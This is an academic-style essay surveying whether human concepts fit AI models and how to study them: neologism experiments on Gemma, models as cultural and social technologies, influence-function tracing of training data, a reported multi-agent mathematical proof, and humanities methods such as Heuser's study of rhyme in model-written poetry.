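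- **Scoring.** Suppose SmartCredit gives a borrower who really is high risk a probability of only 0.01 of being so. One common scoring rule, the Brier score, sets the penalty at (1 − 0.01)² + (0 − 0.99)² = 1.9602. At a probability of 0.001, the penalty rises to just 1.9960. Another rule, log-loss, uses −log₁₀(*p*), so the penalty goes from 2 to 3. Training with log-loss therefore does more to remove confident mistakes, and the program may end up tracking a slightly different group of borrowers.

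Cappelen and Dever would choose between theories of what a system's outputs mean by asking which one gives its users the most knowledge. This makes sense for a credit score, which exists to inform a bank. It suits direct study less well, because the meaning of the outputs would then depend partly on what observers hoped to learn.

A language model that writes English could be using our words to express contents of its own, some of which might have no counterpart in any human language. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue only that this is possible. They consider the view that the conventions of English fix what an English sentence means, whatever produced it, and answer that nothing forces us to accept it for GPT-3. They imagine a data-mining system that looks for the reason people in some community are dying younger, and finds a cause that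 fits none of our categories, such as "disease" or "violence". Abstracting from human theories might then not be enough.

The reply about English conventions seems to me half right for questionnaires. Conventions determine what "I enjoy parties" means, but not whether the sentence reports anything about the model that produced it, which is what the researcher needs to know.

### New words for machine concepts

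Cappelen and Dever treat alien concepts as a possibility, while Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, take it as a premise that people and machines sort the world differently. They give an example from chess, where researchers extracted strategic concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. The researchers then taught these concepts to four top grandmasters, who had not known them before but were able to learn them.

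Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's other premise is that researchers like to find human-looking things in networks. In 2017, OpenAI found a single unit in a network, now known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would label its concept "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. They conclude that understanding AI requires new words, each precise enough to be informative and general enough to reuse.

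They began with Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, and tried to teach it a word for its own idea of a good answer. They sampled several answers to each question, had Gemma score them, and trained the word on the contrast between the best and the worst. Gemma scored answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when the request was for answers that were "extremely" that word, and 3.2 when it was for "extremely not" that word. The gap is modest, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4.

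Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method much more thoroughly. In the simplest case, they taught a small version of Gemma a word for one-sentence answers:

1. They added a new word to the model's vocabulary. A model represents each word by a list of numbers, and they started the new word with the numbers for "accurate", which has nothing to do with length.
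2. They took 700 questions and added "Give me a ___ answer" to each, with the new word in the blank. They paired each question with one-sentence answers from a stronger model and with Gemma's usual long ones.
3. They adjusted the new word's numbers to make the short answers more likely and the long ones less so. They changed nothing else, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.
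4. They used the word in 100 questions that had played no part in the training.
5. They asked the model what the word meant.
6. They put the model's own description, or a synonym it had offered, in place of the new word and checked whether the effect was the same.

They repeated this for seven concepts. The table shows how far each wording moved Gemma from its usual behaviour towards the training examples, as a percentage of the full distance. A figure above 100% means the model went further than the examples.

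| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

One synonym that Gemma offered for the one-sentence word was "lack", which Hewitt and colleagues call a machine-only synonym. An English speaker would not take "Give me a lack answer" as a request to be brief. Yet in an informal trial, it cut Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 on average. It also cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model that had never encountered the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

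One objection to coining new words is that ordinary language can already describe any concept, though perhaps at length. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely concede this, but answer that short words are easier to combine, as "house" gives us "houseboat". The later experiment supports the objection more than their answer, because ordinary English descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words on average. However, another model, Gemini, had to condense those descriptions from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire.

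The researchers had also picked the seven concepts in advance, and all were human ones. So the table shows that a new word can convey a human concept to a model, but it is much weaker evidence that models have concepts we lack. The team came closer to a machine concept when they trained a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would rate as more probable, a property with no everyday name. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt contained the word, and 28% when it contained examples instead.

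"Lack" also shows that a familiar word can affect a model in a way that no amount of pretesting on people would reveal, which matters to anyone who gives questionnaires to models.

### Value judgements in "intelligence"

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call intelligence a thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates, like "health". When we call a behaviour intelligent, we are partly saying that it is valuable, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which behaviours are valuable.

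Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find such decisions throughout the definitions of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly a machine whose intelligence rivals a human's. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which assumes that other work matters less. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to enter an average American home and make coffee, which requires physical skill. The well-known "Levels of AGI" framework leaves out physical tasks without explanation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude that people wrongly treat the meaning of machine intelligence as a technical question when it is a political and social one, and that many more people should have a say in it.

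Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that using "intelligence" as shorthand for performance on a stated list of tasks does not reliably avoid the problem, because definitions that start out this way tend not to stay neutral. "Levels of AGI", for example, aims to provide a common language for comparing systems, but recommends including tasks that people value for more than economic reasons. It seems that somebody always has to choose the list, though formal definitions of intelligence are meant to reduce that choice.

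The value judgements in the concept of intelligence are a poor argument for the view that human concepts don't fit AI, because they were there before anyone applied the concept to machines. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find the same judgements in the intelligence testing of people, which critics have long called racist and ableist. They don't regard such judgements as a flaw, as long as people make their values explicit. Doctors study health even though that concept also contains value judgements. Researchers should therefore say whose idea of intelligence they are using.

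In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), the cognitive scientist Guest criticises the use of psychological methods on AI systems "as if on equal epistemic footing with humans". Guest says that probing a neural network with these methods begs the question, because it assumes that the network's psychological standing is comparable to that of a living organism. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Guest and van Rooij have also called current AI systems "decoys", because psychologists are tempted to mistake the systems' success at a task for human-like cognition.

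Machine psychologists can fairly reply that an experiment does not make this assumption if the model can fail it. The control in the moved-chocolate test, for example, can reveal that a model is only repeating a familiar answer. Researchers make the assumption later, if they take a pass as proof that the model has the same ability as a child. Guest's objection therefore applies to many interpretations of these experiments but to few of the experiments themselves.

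Guest would study the relationship between a technology and human thinking instead. A calculator saves time for an adult who can already add, but it can keep a child from learning how. No test of the calculator alone would reveal this difference. However, Guest counts as AI any relationship in which an artefact appears to do some human cognitive work. That includes alarm clocks, because they replaced the people who used to go round waking others. A social scientist who accepts this definition gives up direct study rather than finding better concepts for it.

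### Revising a concept or replacing it

The main reply to all these critics is that people have extended such concepts before. Some philosophers once held that animals were machines without feeling and that thought required speech. Evidence about animals changed many minds, and we now use "thought" and "pain" more widely than those philosophers did. Evidence about AI systems could change our use of "mind" and "reasoning" in the same way. On this view, it is circular to say that a model can't reason because only people reason, and Wolfe's definition of the social has much the same fault.

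In *Beyond Human Categories* (2026), the cognitive scientist Don Norman argues against stretching human concepts to cover AI. He says that questions such as whether AI thinks, is conscious or has emotions "make no sense" for systems that arose so differently from living things. He adds that science hasn't answered these questions even for people. That is a reason for modesty, but a question can be meaningful even if it hasn't been answered. Norman also finds human terms hard to avoid. He describes AI as "knowledgeable yet naive" and recommends understanding it through distributed cognition, the idea that thinking is spread over people and their tools, which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins introduced in the 1990s. Norman's replacement for human categories is therefore an older theory of human cognition, extended to include AI.

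An example from Cappelen and Dever suggests that we revise a concept when we change the conditions for applying it but keep its function, and replace it when the function goes too, even if we keep the word. A recession is a slowdown in economic activity, and unemployment is only one of the forms it takes among us. Creatures with no banks, jobs or money could therefore still have a recession if their bartering slowed down, but their recession could not consist in everybody needing a haircut.

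A construct in social science is useful largely because of the predictions it supports. We expect an extraverted person to seek company and talk readily to strangers, as well as to give certain answers on a questionnaire. Researchers can check whether the corresponding behaviours go together in a model. If some of them do, a narrower concept of extraversion may still apply. But "extraversion" describes only the model's questionnaire answers if those answers predict nothing else it does.

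Most concepts made for humans will probably still apply to AI systems in part. "Understanding" has no agreed definition even for humans, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits current models with "functional understanding" in limited domains, because they generalise systematically and reason in several steps. But they lack bodies and do not keep learning from experience as people do. If a student explains a proof well, we expect her to manage a similar one today and to remember the method next month. We may reasonably expect a model to manage the similar proof, but not to remember the method after the conversation ends. The adjective "functional" is useful if readers can tell from it which expectations to drop. The cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul similarly use "instrumental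 knowledge" to mean statistical connections that allow useful predictions without a human grasp of concepts.

How far a concept applies to AI systems also depends on which theory of it a researcher already holds. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) shows this for belief and desire. Some philosophers define these states by how they dispose a creature to think and act, and on that definition an AI agent can have them. Others define them by their place in a scientific theory of human cognition, and may deny that an AI agent has them because its internal workings are so different from ours. Two researchers could therefore agree on everything an agent does and still disagree about whether the concept of belief needs revising.

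Stretching existing words and coining new ones can both go wrong. Cappelen and Dever describe a theory that stretches words so far that a pet rock can report snow and a cluster of quartz crystals gives the report its meaning. They consider it too alien to count as a theory of meaning. A new word, on the other hand, can be empty. They imagine defining "gloobish" as whatever feature an AI system has picked out when its red light flashes. The definition is clear, but learning it teaches us nothing new about the feature. The words that Hewitt and colleagues taught to Gemma are more informative, since each has a measured effect on what the model writes, but most of their content comes from concepts people already had, such as flattery and brevity.

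## The case for studying AI models as cultural and social technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans compare large models with print, markets and bureaucracies, through which people use information that other people have accumulated. Social scientists have studied such systems since the Industrial Revolution. Researchers who stretch old words to fit AI models and those who coin new ones both assume that a model could have traits or concepts of its own, but these four do not start from that assumption.

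Two of them went further in *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which calls it a category error, a mistake about what kind of thing something is, to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. If Farrell and Shalizi are right, the proposal to study models as social actors starts from a mistake, and so does most machine psychology.

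### Print, markets and bureaucracies

Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind, as writing and sound recording did, and a social technology as one that reorganises relations between people. He thinks language models do both. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing, through the machine, with thousands of people who wrote such letters and with the workers who rated the model's answers during its later training. Farrell and Shalizi concentrate on the social aspect, while literary scholars such as Leif Weatherby and Ted Underwood have taken more interest in the cultural one.

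The four authors separate this claim about what models are from any claim about how much models will matter. Steam power, for example, had cultural effects but was not a cultural technology, and Wikipedia is a cultural technology even though its effects may be limited.

They also explain why people so easily mistake a model for a person. People have always passed on information through stories about invented characters, and they talk about markets and states as if they had intentions. The law treats companies as persons. On this account, a chatbot is another invented character, based on a very large body of text.

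One critic, William Cullerne Bown, accepts that AI models are cultural technologies but not that they are social ones. He objects that a market produces a single number and an election picks a winner, and that a language model does nothing like either. Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, replies that bureaucracies produce classification systems, which people can use for many tasks, as they can a model. This works for bureaucracies but doesn't answer Bown's point about markets, because a price can't be reworded on request as a model's output can.

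Others want to study these systems with social science and still call them agents. *Stop saying LLM* (2025) proposes the term "artificial discursive agents" and suggests studying them with discourse analysis, which examines how people use language in particular social situations. Models can therefore be classed as part of social life without denying that they are agents, and anyone who does deny it needs a separate argument.

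### Coarse-graining

Farrell and Shalizi borrow Herbert Simon's idea that people have too little mental capacity for the world they live in, so they build institutions that simplify it. Farrell and Shalizi call these simplifications coarse-grainings, which are summaries that keep some features of something complex and discard the rest.

A market price is the classic example. A baker who sees the price of flour rise can buy less of it without knowing whether a drought or a war is responsible. But the price may also leave out things that matter, such as carbon emissions, unless a government taxes them. A census category does similar work for an official who has to plan for millions of people she will never meet. Farrell and Shalizi suggest comparing such technologies by what they lose and whom they empower:

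| | Market price | Census category | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | What many buyers and sellers know and want | The circumstances of millions of people | Text by millions of writers, then people's ratings of the model's answers |
| What it keeps | One number | A count for each category | Patterns in how words follow one another |
| What it loses | The reasons behind the number, and harm to outsiders | Differences within a category, and people who fit none | Rare cases, and who wrote what |
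| Who can gain power | Firms that don't pay for the harm they do | Officials who choose the categories | Companies that own the model |

The essay's best example of power comes from nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants there sorted grain into a few broad grades so that distant buyers could trust the grade without inspecting the grain. Grain elevator owners bought from farmers and mixed the grades, adding just enough good grain to poor grain for the whole lot to qualify for a better price. The farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the scheme looked like a technical matter.

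A language model loses information partly because its developers train it to do well on average. Suppose a benefits office receives 100 applications that a simple statistical model cannot tell apart. Ninety-five will take 10 days and five will take 50. The single forecast with the smallest average squared error is the mean, (95 × 10 + 5 × 50) / 100 = 12 days. This is wrong by 2 days for most applicants and by 38 days for the other five, who cannot tell from the forecast that they will wait longer. A language model distinguishes between cases far more finely, but the same trade-off applies wherever it treats different cases as similar.

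A language model is also harder to inspect than older technologies such as the census. A census office can publish its categories, but nobody can list the distinctions that a language model ignores. Farrell and Shalizi expect that some people will be harmed by a simplification they can't describe.

This is a useful way to describe a model, but it can't show that a model isn't an agent, because agents rely on coarse-grainings too. Farrell and Shalizi's own examples include macaques, which exchange signals of submission so they don't need to remember every fight. People use gossip to keep track of one another.

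Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that large models are not agents because they don't do what agents do. People and other animals, they say, perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in and design new goals. They say large models just sample and generate text and images, with no conception of truth and falsity. Shalizi adds that telling a model to "be an agent" only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent.

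### Tracing an answer to its sources

If a model connects its users with the people who wrote its training text, a researcher should be able to find out which people. Shalizi says that anyone with the right access can trace and measure the connection using influence functions. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply this method to language models with at least 810 million internal numbers. It estimates how much one training text affects one answer:

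1. Choose an answer to explain.
2. Take a text from the training data and calculate which way it pushes each of the model's internal numbers.
3. Correct for how firmly the rest of the training holds those numbers in place. This firmness is called curvature.
4. Calculate how much the resulting shift would raise or lower the probability of the answer. The change is the text's influence.
5. Repeat for other texts and rank them.

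Suppose a model has only one internal number, a text pushes that number up with a strength of 2, and the curvature is 4. The number then rises by 2/4 = 0.5. If each unit of increase adds 3 to the logarithm of the answer's probability, the text's influence is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A second text that pushes the number down with a strength of 1 has an influence of 3 × (−1/4) = −0.75, so it makes the answer less likely.

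The largest model in the study had 52 billion internal numbers, so the table describing its curvature would have 52 billion rows and 52 billion columns. The third step requires inverting that table. Grosse and colleagues therefore used an approximation that is orders of magnitude faster than older estimates and, in their experiments, about as accurate. They also checked fewer texts by filtering for words shared with the question and answer.

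Many of the answers in the influence study came from an AI assistant larger than any of the models studied. Because the patterns of influence changed a good deal with model size, Grosse and colleagues weren't sure how far their conclusions applied to the assistant. Bau Lab's teaching page *Importance of training data points* explains that the influence scores come closer to the effect of adjusting the finished model slightly on one text while holding it near its present state. They don't approximate well what would happen if developers removed the text and retrained the model from scratch.

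The calculation still takes too much computing power for the largest collections of text, so some researchers look instead for training text that resembles a model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all the training data of the OLMo models, which is 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest model. The tool finds passages in an answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps the long and unusual ones, and shows the documents that contain them in about four and a half seconds. When an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits.

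Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own method, which retrieves training passages whose internal representations resemble the answer's. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) still calls it an open problem to find which training data most influenced an output.

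Tracing could nevertheless help settle whether a model that gives consistent advice about pensions has something like a value or is repeating what people have written. Repetition would seem more likely if the most influential texts were near copies of the model's answer, and less likely if they were about other subjects and shared only a general idea with it.

To do this, researchers need access to the model and its training data, and the makers of commercial models rarely disclose the data. Influence scores may become evidence in disputes about who deserves payment or credit. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim, and recommends against relying on a single kind of method.

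### A model inside a bureaucracy

Most of the research that Farrell and Shalizi want concerns how AI models interact with older institutions. One of their cases is the Chinese state. Senior party officials find it hard to learn what is happening below them, because junior officials distort policies to their own advantage and discourage the public from complaining to the centre. Senior officials have therefore used statistics in place of direct knowledge, rewarding or sidelining provincial administrators according to figures such as economic growth. The administrators learned to manipulate the figures, so their superiors looked for better ones.

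Now suppose the centre asks a language model to read the provinces' documents and assess the officials who run them. The centre could gain power because a model can read far more than any inspector, but provincial officials can tell their staff what to write, and the model has only those documents to go on. Farrell and Shalizi expect the old contest between the centre and its officials to continue when language models are used. They don't predict who will win, because that depends on details of the technology and on how people respond to it.

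A researcher could study this by comparing the model's assessments with evidence the officials don't control, such as satellite images of city lights. She would also have to test how much a flattering document changes the model's assessment, and whether rewording the question changes it too. These are ordinary experiments on a model's behaviour, so the research programme depends on direct study more than its rhetoric suggests, even though its main interest is the effect of models on society.

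Farrell and Shalizi argue against the prediction that a sufficiently general AI will carry out leaders' orders without the distortions that human officials introduce. They reply that officials do much more than carry out orders. In the first half of the twentieth century, for example, the American agency in charge of public works had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. A computer can maximise a stated goal, but no calculation determines how much of one goal to give up for the other.

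### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The 2025 article said that large models are "fundamentally different from intelligent agents" and that "scaling" (giving current designs more data and computing power) would not change this. It allowed that future systems could be more like agents, but described these as hypothetical.

In September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The problem is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The agents proved that a fluid that starts out smooth, under a smooth outside force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they sent one another 2.7 million messages.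 An OpenAI model then spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

People directed much of the work. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and gave different versions to different groups of agents. When about 100 agents solved a related problem, the staff moved others to Navier–Stokes. They also used an AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

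Even so, Shalizi's claim that language models aren't reasoning or planning systems "or anything of that sort" no longer accurately describes what they can do. He compared fear of uncontrollable AI with nightmares about library card catalogues running wild, but language models can supply the missing step in a proof, which a card catalogue can't do. The agents also meet part of the article's description of an agent, because they acted, observed the results and changed course, although people gave them their main goal.

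The prediction about scaling is harder to judge because OpenAI didn't say how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from other changes in training. But the article's advice to treat agents as a matter for the future is still hard to defend, because agents built from language models now work for days on problems that no one had been able to solve.

Shalizi describes a model as reproducing the distribution of its training text, but admits in a footnote that later training is aimed, to some extent, at a different distribution. This leaves a gap in his account, because the more this later training shapes a model, the less the model resembles a summary of what people have written.

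Some of the essay's other claims about performance now need new tests. In May 2026, Farrell and Shalizi wrote that models tend to become "hot messes" the longer they reason, and that scaling can't readily fix this. They also cited a 2024 argument that AI is poorly suited to finding new ideas in public comments. The proof doesn't refute either claim, since a computer can check a proof but not the value of a citizen's suggestion. But the proof makes it unwise to assume that these weaknesses are permanent.

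Other parts of the view don't depend on how capable models are. A group of agents can be a social technology. A market is one, and it consists of people with their own goals. In 1956, before their computer was available, Simon and Allen Newell ran an early AI program using Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students, who each held an index card and carried out one part of the program. The 2025 article even suggested building "society-like" systems in which different models debate and combine their perspectives. OpenAI's agents all ran on versions of one model, but the staff encouraged different groups to try different approaches and then shared the results. The categories "agent" and "social technology" are therefore compatible, and the charge of a category error is too strong. The article's more cautious wording, that models should not be viewed "primarily" as agents, is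 easier to defend.

The proof also depended heavily on other people's work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the approach to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had shown how to combine an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one that blows up, but their method required an outside force that was not smooth. The AI system found a way to make the force smooth. A study of the agents alone would therefore miss much of the explanation for the proof, although this dependence doesn't prove that the agents merely transmitted what others knew, since human mathematicians also build on their predecessors.

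Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues had predicted trouble over this kind of debt, arguing that every new cultural technology sets the people who produce information against those who distribute it, because each side profits when it gets the other's contribution cheaply. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and they had put their drafts into an OpenAI coding tool. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release. It also says that data derived from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it can't rule this out. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that researchers may now stop sharing promising ideas.

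Whether those drafts affected the proof is a question about how training data influences a model's output. An outside researcher would need the model and its training data to investigate this, and only OpenAI has them.

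## The case for interpretive methods from the humanities

Even if a researcher could name every text that influenced a chatbot's answer, she would still have to work out what the answer means. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a poem and gets four rhyming stanzas about autumn. A program can count the rhymes, but a reader who knows some literary history will also notice that the form is old-fashioned for a machine trained largely on recent text, since published poets had mostly given up rhyme by the middle of the twentieth century. A schoolteacher and a poet may reasonably disagree about whether the poem resembles a Victorian hymn or a greeting card, depending on which other texts they compare it with.

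Scholars in the humanities train for years to make and defend such judgements. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (Klein, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of *Constab Ballads*, a 1912 book by the Jamaican-American poet Claude McKay. To interpret it, a scholar has to read McKay's version of a Jamaican dialect, know Caribbean history and the dialect poetry of the time, and understand how the print and online editions shape what she sees. She then builds a general claim from this one closely studied case.

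Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Hermeneutics*, apply this tradition to AI. They accept that AI models are cultural technologies, but object to treating culture as one more variable to measure. The central idea of hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, is the hermeneutic circle, in which a reader uses a line to form a view of the whole poem, rereads the line in light of that view, and repeats. With a chatbot, particular conversations correspond to the line, and the model's design and training correspond to the poem. Kommers and colleagues compare marking a cultural output right or wrong with asking whether *Anna Karenina* is a better novel than *Jane Eyre*. A reader can argue for an answer, but only after saying what they value in a novel.

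They also find the hermeneutic circle inside the network, because the network adjusts its representation of each token in light of the others. This analogy is about form and doesn't show that the network interprets anything. The case for interpreting a model's output doesn't depend on it.

### Language without a speaker

Many literary scholars stopped requiring an author's intention decades ago, so by their standards a chatbot's poem can have meaning to interpret even if nobody meant anything by it. Klein and colleagues cite Roland Barthes, who argued that a text's meaning depends on the reader's interpretation rather than the author's intention.

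The literary scholar Leif Weatherby goes further in *Language Machines* (2025), where he treats a model's output as real language with no speaker's mind behind it. He relies on the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a word gets its meaning from its place among all the other words. English "sheep", for example, has a narrower meaning than French *mouton*, which covers both the animal and the meat, because English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat. In an interview with Robin Manley, Weatherby explains that language models fit this account because developers compress a huge amount of text into one mathematical structure that users sample from. He concludes that we have captured what is essential to language without capturing intelligence.

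Weatherby objects to what he calls remainder humanism, the habit of saying that machines can do something but people do it better or more truly. Critics who argue this way have to narrow their claims whenever machines improve, as happened with Wolfe's example of translation.

Part of Weatherby's evidence is that neither people nor detection software can reliably tell a model's writing from a person's. That may be true of a single essay, but patterns can show up across thousands of texts. Kirschenbaum (2025), reviewing the book in *Critical Inquiry*, also points out that it makes claims about language in general but takes its examples only from English and German. Because the theory applies equally to every language model, it can't explain why one model's poems rhyme more than another's.

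Esposito, in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, also explains meaning without appealing to the speaker's mind, but she locates it in what readers make of a text. She follows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that people can communicate without sharing a thought. An article succeeds as communication if readers use it to form their own thoughts, which will differ from the author's. On this view, an algorithm that understands nothing can take part in communication as long as people can use its output in the same way. A follower of Weatherby would study how the words of the autumn poem relate to the rest of the language, while a follower of Esposito would ask what the person who requested the poem did with it.

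Luhmann's definition leaves open whether either party understands anything, so it can't support Esposito's claim that algorithms understand nothing. Her reason for that claim is that algorithms work by finding patterns in data. Her account also explains little about machines that write to each other. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, sent one another far more messages than people could have read at the time.

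### Reading fifteen thousand poems

Each answer from a chatbot is one random draw from many possible answers, which makes close reading difficult. *Jane Eyre* has one text, but a chatbot asked again for a poem about autumn might switch to free verse. A subtle reading of the first poem would then find meaning in features that arose by chance.

Critics can reply by reading many samples of a model's output and by saying what would count against their interpretation. Heuser (2025) did both in *Cultural Collapse*. He suspected that models produce an idealised version of culture, more regular than what people wrote in any period. If so, he reasoned, their poems should rhyme more often than even the most traditional human poetry, and should keep rhyming when the prompt forbids it. Similar distortions should appear outside poetry.

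Heuser used 22 prompts to collect 15,018 poems from nine models and compared them with published poems by poets born between 1600 and 2000. A program compared the sounds at the ends of lines and counted a poem as rhymed if at least 40% of its lines rhymed. When he checked the program against human labels, 88% of the poems it marked as rhymed were rhymed, and it found 90% of the rhymed poems.

| Heuser: who wrote the poems | Share that rhyme |
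|---|---|
| Published poets, three centuries before the late 1800s | 84–91% |
| Published poets, early twentieth century | 14% |
| Published poets, postwar | 4% |
| Nine models, asked for a poem | 95% |
| Nine models, asked for an unrhymed poem | 53% |

The models differed a good deal in how often they rhymed when told not to. Gemini Pro did so 88% of the time and Llama 3.1 only 25%. All of them are now old, and newer ones may well follow the instruction more often.

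Heuser then looked for a cause. The poems he could trace to the models' training data did not rhyme noticeably more often than the others, so a surplus of rhyming classics doesn't seem to be the reason. He also gave two versions of Llama 3.1 the first five lines of historical poems and had them write the rest. With postwar poems, the version trained to follow instructions rhymed about 60% of the time, while the version trained only to predict text rhymed about 10%.

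This comparison weakens part of Heuser's interpretation. He attributes the rhyming to a "computational logic" that favours regularity over variation. But the version without the later training came fairly close to the postwar poets' 4%, so at least in this model, most of the excess rhyming comes from that training.

Rettberg (2026), in *Do LLMs normalise or idealise?*, reports that her reading group reached a similar view of a companion article by Heuser. The group thought he had focused too much on the training text and too little on the workers who judge a model's answers. Those workers are often hurried and badly paid, and they may expect a poem to rhyme. One member, Marianne Gunderson, added that the web contains a lot of amateur verse, which may rhyme far more than published poetry. Amateur verse can't explain the gap between the two versions of Llama, because both learned from the same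 text, but it might help explain why models rhyme when asked only for "a poem". Researchers could test each explanation. For example, if the workers' taste is responsible, a model trained on the judgements of practising poets should rhyme less.

A critic may also supply the meaning she claims to find, and a large sample does not prevent this. In another experiment, Heuser asked twelve models to imagine being an editor at Random House who has lost the records and must recall whom the firm published in a given year. About half of the writers they listed were white, compared with 90–95% in reality. Heuser concludes that models "correct" the past to suit present values. However, his prompt asked for each writer's race and offered three options: White, Black and Person of Color. A model could have taken this as a request for a varied list. Heuser could test this by asking only for the names of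 real writers and looking up their race himself. If nearly all of them were white, the revised history would be an effect of his original prompt.

### Models trained on the past

Weatherby suspects that models favour present-day meanings. The literary scholar Ted Underwood wants to choose such biases deliberately and make use of them. In *A more interesting upside of AI* (2025), he proposes training models on different periods, languages or genres and using them as reference points on a map of culture. Anthropic had already mapped the concepts inside one of its Claude models and adjusted one of them, after which the model kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Underwood also wants to map the differences between models. He compares this to the invention of writing, which let people step back from speech and examine it.

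Several historical models now exist. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a family of small models trained from scratch on Polish text written up to 1918. Many Polish words that now end in *-cja* used to end in *-cya*. Given text in the old spelling, the largest of these models switched to the modern ending in 3% of the cases counted, compared with 44.5% and 77.3% for two modern Polish models.

A second test measures how well a model predicts text, in bits per byte (lower is better). *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports 1.235 bits per byte for its main model on text from before its cutoff date and 1.604 on later text, about 30% higher.

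Neither test shows that a model has the outlook of its period. *Chronologic* (2026), which presents a benchmark for how well models represent the past, cites the historian Benjamin Breen's finding that training on nineteenth-century text doesn't necessarily give a model a coherent historical point of view. Modern models, meanwhile, have become very good at imitating period style. When a prompt asks GPT-6 for something written in 1884, an automated judge usually dates the result to within four years of 1884.

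GPT-6 exaggerates whatever makes old prose differ from ours. Its characters say "thee" and "thou" where these don't belong, and its women can be absurdly pious. The dates don't show this problem, but reading the answers does. This is good evidence for the value of interpretation, because a reader could tell what was wrong even though the score was excellent. It also fits Heuser's idea that models produce something more typical of a period than the period itself was.

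Historical models inherit the gaps in their archives. *Wieszcz-XIX* includes no newspapers or magazines from Polona, a Polish digital library, because Polona's server refused access to the scanned text when the researchers were collecting data. Klein and colleagues add that some gaps can never be filled, since many people had no chance to leave records. A model trained on old Polish text can represent only what people printed, kept and scanned, which is much less than what Poles of the time thought.

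### Reading the program

In critical code studies, scholars read a program's source code as a text and ask both what it does and what its programmers took for granted. Berry (2025), in *AI Sprints*, describes what he and his colleagues learned when they uncovered the original code of ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. The program made simple changes to users' words, yet users credited it with insight into their feelings. The code is clear evidence that the users supplied this insight themselves.

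ELIZA's code doesn't show why anyone would want such a machine. The literary scholar Nina Beguš, interviewed in Nautilus' *Making AI More Human*, places ELIZA in a tradition that runs from Ovid's Pygmalion, who fell in love with a statue he had made, to Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion*, in which Eliza Doolittle learns upper-class English and then has to pass as a lady. Beguš thinks the fantasy of a perfect artificial companion still limits what people try to make of AI.

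Reading the source code reveals much less about a language model than about ELIZA, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote. Critics can instead read the parts people wrote or chose, such as a chatbot's hidden instructions and training data, if the company releases them. Klein and colleagues describe scholars who trace a dataset's origins and identify who made its parts, much as archivists do with a collection.

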